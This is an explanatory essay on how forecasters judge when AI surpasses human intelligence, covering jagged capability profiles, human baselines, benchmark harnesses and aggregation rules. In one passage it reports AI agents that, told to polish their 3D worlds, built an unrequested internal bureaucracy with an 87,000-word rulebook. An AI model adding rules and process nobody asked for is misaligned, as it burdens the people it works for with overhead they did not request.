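# Forecasting when AI will surpass human intelligence from uneven results across domains

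## What uneven ability is, and why forecasters disagree about the same systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Forecasters have long tried to predict when each will arrive. This looked simpler when machines were worse than people at nearly everything, because "smarter than humans" was a distant condition that nobody had to define exactly. AI systems now beat almost everyone at some tasks and fall well behind ordinary people at others, so any forecast of when AI will surpass human intelligence depends on how the forecaster weighs the strong results against the weak ones. People who weigh them differently can look at the same system and disagree about whether it has already surpassed human intelligence.

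### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (AGI Society), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. That Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived, and he credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

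Both men had a commercial interest in their claims, and not everyone at OpenAI joined in. The company's official account left "AGI" out of its launch posts and listed benchmark results, as The Next Web (2026) noted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Huang's declaration was his second of the year, and TechSpot reported that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia defines AGI as top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026),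 but Huang's post did not use that definition.

A commercial motive is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A week after the launch, the AGI Society tried to find out. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation; the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something its designers cannot explain through its design; the Coffee Test (make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen); the Robot Student Test (earn a degree); and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do the jobs people do for pay. Newer tests include game-playing suites, crash rates for driverless cars, and ten tasks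 from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Nobody had tested Astra on much of this list. The entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Where Astra had been tested, its results varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a desktop computer; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, it scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. The foundation that runs that test said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The Society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

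It also raised the question of which system's abilities belong on the list. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Crediting the proposed proof to Astra treats two systems as one, and a composite of a laboratory's best results in every field will always look more general than any model a customer can use.

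Those percentages may reflect uneven ability, but to show that, we need to compare each score with how people do on the same test. A score of 41% would be a strength on a test that most office workers fail, and 97% would be unremarkable on a test that every schoolchild passes.

### Jaggedness

Researchers noticed uneven ability in computers before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to make computers solve reasoning problems, but very hard to give them the perception and movement that any toddler manages. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and walking in animals, while abstract thought is recent, so people find it hard and wrongly assume it must be hard for machines too. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

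The current word, "jagged", came from a 2023 field experiment on management consultants, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier". They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 consulting tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and scored markedly higher for quality. On a business case designed to make the model fail, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without AI.

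GPT-4 is long obsolete and the numbers are now history. What has lasted is the finding that the difficulty of a task for a person was a poor guide to which side of the frontier it fell on. Consultants could not feel their way along the edge, and when they crossed it they often took the model's wrong answer with them. (One business case is thin support for a general law, though experience since then has mostly agreed with it.)

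*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a more exact definition. It starts from a capability profile, which lists a system's results by domain, and compares each result with a human baseline. Jaggedness is how uneven the profile is relative to that baseline. Humans are also better at some things than others, so a machine with exactly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. A machine that is worse than people by the same margin in every domain also counts as smooth, because the definition treats smoothness as separate from ability.

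Morris and colleagues apply their method to two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored about two standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics (roughly the top 3%) and one below it on visual puzzles (roughly the bottom 16%). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved a little in mathematics and a great deal on the puzzles, where it scored above the average person. Their jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's standardised scores, fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. Two tests are far too few to show that AI in general is becoming less uneven, and the paper offers the figures only to illustrate the method. The paper says little about the difference between its human comparison groups, which were strong competitors for mathematics and people closer to the general public for the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, the same model would have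 had a much higher standardised score in mathematics and looked more jagged.

AI systems' abilities are probably uneven largely because of how developers train them. A language model acquires its broad abilities by predicting huge quantities of text, so it tends to be strong where people have written a lot. Developers then have it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that pass an automatic check. This works well for code, which either runs or fails, and for mathematics with a known answer. It works much less well for a lesson plan or an awkward conversation with a client, because no program can reliably grade them. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make abilities more uneven and that more varied text may even them out, though they tested neither idea. They expect the unevenness to last but concede that it could be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced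 system might learn to correct its own weaknesses.

### Where the peaks and valleys were in November 2026

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who co-wrote the consultant study, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch on 9 November 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a deliberately modest working definition of AGI: an AI that equals most human experts on the majority of intellectual tasks a person can perform at a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which the computer is only one tool among several. Mollick judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met even this definition.

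Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the device, worked out how to drive the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that ran on the first attempt. Mollick also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that uses the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment salespeople which parks and waterworks are about to receive money. Mollick, who marks business plans for a living, said he would have been impressed to receive this one from a team of MBA students.

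Mollick stopped that experiment before the business opened, partly because he feared it would take customers' money and deliver something poor, so the plan is evidence of planning ability but not much evidence of the ability to run a company. He did observe weaknesses in another project, in which Fable rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Neither Mollick's own checks nor other AI systems found major errors, but the first version was joyless. After he complained, the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable's commentary on the poems also confidently explained their rhythm without consulting what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had caught none of them itself.

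Another lapse was not knowing when to stop. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 retells it in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick had Fable lead a group of AI agents in building 3D worlds. They produced 328 in two days, of mixed quality and with repeated themes. He told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. Some days later he found that they had built an internal bureaucracy to do the polishing, with an 87,000-word rulebook.

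These are one expert's trials of tasks he chose, without a control group, and he admits that he can't always tell a model's lack of taste from his own failure to say what he wanted. They still show that the models' weak spots have moved. Only months earlier, Benjamin Todd's survey of definitions, *Do we already have AGI?*, had put managing anything longer than a couple of days first among the things models did worse than almost all humans. By November, Fable 5.2 had directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days without a break and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. But Todd's example was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, whereas an operating system is the sort of long project where a machine can check its own progress. Downes (2026), commenting on Mollick's post, picked out a line in which Mollick wonders, "a bit anxiously", how long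 the jagged phase will last.

### Opposite verdicts

Well before Astra, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They reject requirements that they think critics have wrongly added. General intelligence need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes, or cover everything, since no individual does. It can work quite unlike a human brain, and it can exist without a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

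The four propose tiers of evidence instead of a single test. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they could cite an experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they think is unfair to require because few people ever achieve it. They concluded that the best language models of early 2026 had already met the lower two tiers.

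Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the comment treats people and language models as two black boxes and judges both by their output. Intelligence is the only available explanation of people's behaviour, but a language model's behaviour can also be explained by statistical prediction of the next fragment of text, which Vannacci thinks is sufficient. On this view, AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully account for. That is a very demanding standard, because engineers will always know the operating principle of a machine they built, whatever it goes on to do. The objection also concerns whether performance amounts to intelligence, which a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular kind of work can ignore. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" on the way to its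 conclusion, which is a smaller complaint but matters more for forecasting dates.

The sharper disagreement is over which people to compare AI with and how much weakness to allow. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual person, who also has gaps in ability. Todd answers that employers do not hire people at random for most jobs, so the comparison should be with people who specialise in the task. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". All three are reasonable readings of "human-level", and they lead to different conclusions about the same system.

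| Who, and when | Tasks that count | Human comparison | Weak spots | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Cognitive tasks in several fields | Individual people, up to expert level | Allowed, since every person has them | Already there |
| Todd, early 2026 | Non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation | People skilled at the task | Allowed on a minority of tasks | Not yet |
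| Walsh, in Information Age, September 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | As low as an eight-year-old | None allowed | Not yet |
| Mollick, November 2026 | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | Allowed on a minority of tasks | Almost |

The models that received an outright "yes" in February were weaker than the one that received an "almost" in November. The difference in standards can explain this, but progress in AI cannot.

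Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers an explanation for why this happens now and did not happen earlier. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, Toner argues, all the rival definitions of AGI might have been met at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Because progress is uneven, a definition based on exam questions is met early, one that includes learning on the job is met later, and one that includes plumbing later still. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge from inside. Serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Toner recommends dropping the word and naming the milestone that matters for the argument at hand, such as fully automated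 AI research or an AI economy that can keep itself running without people.

How much jaggedness spreads the dates depends on how quickly the lagging domains improve as well as how far behind they are. A large gap that closes quickly delays meeting the stricter definitions by months, while a small gap that persists can delay it for many years. Toner's argument therefore shows that the dates can differ, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

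A concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. Toner grants that love and justice are fuzzy too, and that people still find the words useful. A driver two hundred miles from London knows that the city lies ahead, and passengers who argue in the outer suburbs about whether they have arrived will agree by Trafalgar Square. During the ambiguous period, a listener learns very little from a date given without a definition, as Toner complains. But that period will end when even Walsh cannot find an eight-year-old who outperforms the systems.

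### From a profile to a date

A forecaster has to make five choices to get from uneven results to a year. The first is the profile, meaning which domains count and which system to test. The second is the human baseline, which is hard to define. Responding to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The third choice is an aggregation rule, a formula or criterion that turns the profile into one number or verdict, and the fourth is the threshold that the result has to reach. The last is how to extrapolate to a date, which depends on the other four.

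A hypothetical example shows how much the rule for combining results across domains can matter. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of human experts in nine domains and at the 10th percentile in a tenth, and the threshold is the 50th. A forecaster who uses a simple average gives the system a score of 86.5 and concludes that it has already passed the threshold. A forecaster who uses the weakest domain gives it a score of 10, so the date it passes depends entirely on how fast the tenth domain improves. The two forecasters agree about every measurement, and another year of data on the nine strong domains would not bring their forecasts any closer.

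Most definitions in use belong to one of three families, which differ in where they set the threshold. Benchmark definitions set it on test scores, as Nvidia's does with professional exams. Task and job definitions, such as OpenAI's formula about "economically valuable work", set it on the work that AI can do as well as the people now paid for it. Economic definitions set it on consequences such as growth, wages and output. An example is Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI", which Todd describes as AI able to cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

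## Which humans to compare with, and how to put scores on one scale

A human baseline might consist of typical adults, educated adults, experts in the field, the single best performer, or a group whose members make up for each other's gaps. The same AI system can surpass one of these baselines and be well behind another, so a forecaster's conclusion can depend on which one they choose.

### From a typical adult to a group

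ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, shows how much the choice matters. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Morris and colleagues put the average human score at 64.2%. Two people who tried the private version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the test, and together they solved every puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro, at 75%, therefore beat the average person and lost to both of these individuals. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. That is a shade above either person and a shade below the pair. (The figures come from different selections of puzzles, so half a point means little.)

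The pair's 100% counts every puzzle that either of them solved. ARC Prize uses a similar method to support its statement that people can solve all of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that no puzzle is impossible for people, but one person taking the whole test would probably score lower than the group.

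The gap between one person and a crowd widens as more domains are compared, because no one is good at everything. If ten abilities were independent of one another, half of all people would beat the median in any one of them, but only one in 1,024 would beat it in all ten. Only one in 10^20 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, which means nobody among eight billion people. Real abilities tend to go together, so all-rounders are more common than this implies, but they still get rarer as domains are added. A machine at the median in every domain is therefore already more of an all-rounder than most people. A machine that beats the best human in each domain has outperformed a combination of different people that no single person matches. Superintelligence is usually defined as roughly that, whereas being "smarter than a human" requires only outperforming one person.

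The right comparison depends on what the forecast is for. Morris and colleagues point out that data on average adults are easier to get, but that experts are the better comparison for skills with economic or safety consequences. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking wants to know how a system compares with skilled programmers, and would learn almost nothing from a comparison with average adults. Employers care about how it compares with the people they would otherwise pay, which belongs with the counting of tasks and jobs.

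The gap between possible human baselines also varies by domain. Nearly everyone can count the mugs in a photograph, so the median adult and the best adult score almost the same. In competition mathematics the gap is very large, and an AI system may take years to cross it. A forecast based on experts will therefore be much later than one based on typical adults in some domains and hardly later in others.

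### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a way to build a capability profile with a proper human comparison. They think earlier proposals, including the ten-domain AGI score of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. The list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Generation includes controlling a body or robot limbs, so on a strict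 reading a chatbot with no robot lacks part of that faculty.

The protocol has three steps. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept private, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people, and some should be easy for people but hard for AI. Researchers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

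Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They reason that real-world work draws on abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually improve through schooling. Excluding adults with less schooling probably raises the human baseline somewhat, but it is still far below the level of an expert panel.

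Three hypothetical systems illustrate the possible results. The first scores below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with some real-world work, however strong it is in the others. The second beats the median in all ten and would probably do well in many settings. The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover.

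Even that last profile would not settle the matter, because an affordable sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. In a country with 100 million adults of the required education, a million are above the 99th percentile in any given faculty, including nearly everyone one would call brilliant at it. A representative sample of a thousand would have about ten people above that line and very likely no world-class mathematician. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test, matching or beating the best person in the sample in every faculty, but the maximum depends on one person's result and its uncertainty is hard to estimate. (Their illustration of the strongest system uses the sample maximum, although the text says 99th percentile.) Neither test supports the claim that a system is better than the best humans, because researchers would have to seek out those people to make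 that comparison.

The framework produces a profile of ten percentiles but has no formula for combining them and no score at which a system becomes AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that falling behind people in even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence, which leans towards judging a system by its weakest domain. They also don't settle how to get each faculty's percentile from its many separate tasks. One could simply combine the task scores, or fit a statistical model that estimates ability while allowing for how hard each item is. Two laboratories could therefore follow the protocol and still report different percentiles for the same system's reasoning.

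The more serious limitation is missing data. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. No one has shown how much a low percentile in attention, for example, reduces a system's performance in actual work. The ten faculties also leave out speed, although a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

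### Z-scores and the jaggedness index

A percentile is easy to read, but it stops registering progress once a system has passed everyone in the sample. Morris and colleagues use a scale with more room at the top. They take the model's score x on a task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average:

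z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average, and −1 means one below. They then clip z-scores at a limit C, set at 3 in their example, so anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without a limit, one extremely high score could outweigh the rest of the profile, and a task on which every person scores the same would make σ zero and the z-score infinite.

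Their worked example uses AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with fifteen problems, and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The mathematics competitors averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above their average. On ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41% becomes −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, which convert to 2.29 and 0.47.

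In symbols, the jaggedness index J of the clipped scores is:

J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N )

Here z̄ is the average of the clipped scores and N is the number of tasks. With two tasks, the formula gives half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 3.01 apart, which gives 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, which gives 0.91. The average z-score also rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model was both stronger and more even across these tests.

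A third test could have reversed the trend. If both models had also scored −2 in another domain, the index would have risen from 1.70 to 1.76, and the newer model would have looked slightly more jagged than the old one. So both the direction and the size of the trend depend on which tasks are included.

The tests also cap how high a z-score can go. A perfect 15 on AIME gives a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives 1.57. A model that never made a mistake on either would still have a jaggedness index of about 0.47, because ordinary people's scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles vary widely and leave little room above them. Converting these z-scores into percentiles adds another distortion, because Morris and colleagues assume that human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A bell curve with the average and spread of the puzzle scores would put about one person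 in seventeen above 100%. Burnell and colleagues propose counting how many people in the sample the system beat, which avoids this problem.

Clipping matters more as systems pull further ahead of people. If a system has unclipped z-scores of 4 in one domain and 0 in another, and its successor has 12 and 1, the gap between the domains grows from 4 to 11. After clipping at 3, the scores become 3 and 0 for the first system and 3 and 1 for the successor. The index falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the successor counts as smoother even though the gap has widened. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human landmark such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1), or using a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

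Clipping does no harm when the forecaster only wants to know when AI will have passed people in every domain, since being twelve standard deviations better at mathematics doesn't make a system any better at judging a client's mood. But it discards some of the most important information for predicting how AI will affect the world, because a system vastly better than any mathematician could change mathematics while its other scores stayed ordinary.

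### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A single model can also get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

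Scores depend on how few actions a player needs to finish each level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a rival way of running the test, gives the official formula as the square of h/a, up to a maximum of 1.15. Here a is the number of actions the player took, and h is roughly the median number among first-time human players who completed the level. If h is 30, a system that needs 30 actions earns 1 and one that needs 60 earns 0.25. An unfinished level earns nothing, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

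ARC Prize took its human figures from about 500 members of the public. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, but it counted only those who completed the level, so people who gave up do not lower the standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. This is consistent with the 100% figure for humans, which describes what people can solve collectively.

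ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap between Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup and its 99.9% on an adapted one. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarise long histories, a step called compaction. Reasoning effort mattered much less, as Astra still reached 96.7% on the adapted setup at the lowest effort setting. The adapted run that reached 99.9% cost about $18,800, against $26,100 for the standard run.

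OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The model scored 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction on. ARC Prize answered that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup.

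Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. Using the same setup for every model is better for ranking different companies' models. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since no human tester had to forget the reasoning behind each move and start again from written notes. On that setup, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that this matches and surpasses people by the test's own measure, and now reports both kinds of result.

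Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%, and many outlets compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard setup. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done the same. A trend line through those two scores would reflect a change of software as well as a change of model.

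By November the highest scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard were close to the maximum, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% came with an adapted setup. On the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2.

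| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but trails it on the highest scores. Whether this domain still counts as unfinished also depends on the choice of setup.

### Right once and right every time

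Most tests give credit for a correct answer without checking whether the model would give it again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November, does check this. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but its questions are ones that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

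The exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family starts from a seed question. The three variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The seed also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of the questions stay private.

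The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four members of a family, the average for those five fell to about 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same five models scored 100% when they had several tries and got credit for succeeding at least once, so they were able to answer every family but did not do so every time.

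The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random. On the usual reading of the scoring, a model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a family, four tries at each of four questions. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would pass only about 61% of the time. The actual figure of 86% suggests that errors cluster in particular families, and so reflect specific weaknesses more than general carelessness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions and paths and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text.

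These percentages don't estimate how often AI fails at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. People aren't perfectly consistent either, and someone asked to count steaming mugs sixteen times would probably miscount occasionally. A fair human baseline would ask people the same questions just as many times.

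Consistency matters most in long tasks. A system that got each step right 97% of the time and never caught its own mistakes would have less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps correctly. A forecaster should therefore use the stricter score to predict when AI can work unsupervised, but can use the generous one to judge whether AI can ever solve a certain kind of problem.

### One model, a system with tools, or the best of several

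The last choice is whether to let the model use tools. Humanity's First Exam uses single questions with no outside software, so that the results reflect the model alone. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a workspace where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

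Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, which is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A test of memory for historical events also becomes a test of web searching if the system can go online. To address this, they propose giving the human participants the same tools. Morris and colleagues instead compare a model without tools to people without tools, which they describe as a simplification. Either approach is defensible, but giving tools to only one side favours that side.

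A comparison can also take the best result in each domain from whichever system achieved it. The AGI Society's Navier–Stokes example was a case of this, and two public models give a milder one. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2, by 95.8% to 93.8%, but Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, with 79%. Taking the better result on each test gives a pair of scores that neither model has.

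The difference there is small, but a profile that takes the best score in each domain from several systems can only rise as more systems are added, and the effect is largest in the weakest domain. If three systems each did terribly in a different domain, the pooled profile would have no terrible domain. A forecaster who judges by the weakest result would then conclude that AI had passed people in every domain, even though each system still failed badly in one.

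Pooling scores across models can reflect a real capability when software sends each request to the most suitable model and the work divides neatly into separate requests. This would help much less with a task that needs several abilities at once, such as an engineering problem where the reasoning depends on reading a diagram correctly. If the comparison pools specialist models, it should also pool people, as with the pair who together solved every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle when neither had done so alone.

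## Averages, thresholds and weakest domains as rules for adding up

Some aggregation rules, such as a plain average, are compensatory, meaning that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Under other rules, a weak domain limits the overall result however strong the other domains are. The choice of rule affects both how close a system seems to be to human level today and how quickly systems seem to be approaching it.

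### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known average in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities, and they score systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of domains on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, adapting ten of its broad abilities and making each worth ten points. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. From more than a century of test results, they derived a hierarchy with a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as linking two unrelated items in memory. Most major intelligence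 tests that clinicians give now follow this hierarchy.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
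| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can check a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. It excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and requires only what one educated person can usually do, not the combined knowledge of all educated people.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott explain where GPT-5 lost points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). It scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test where people average 88.9%, and it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. It scored zero for memory storage because a model's internal settings no longer change after training, so it starts each session with no memory of the last. Keeping a very long record of the current conversation in view can mask this, but Khoja and Hiscott call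 that a "capability contortion" that fails over weeks or months.

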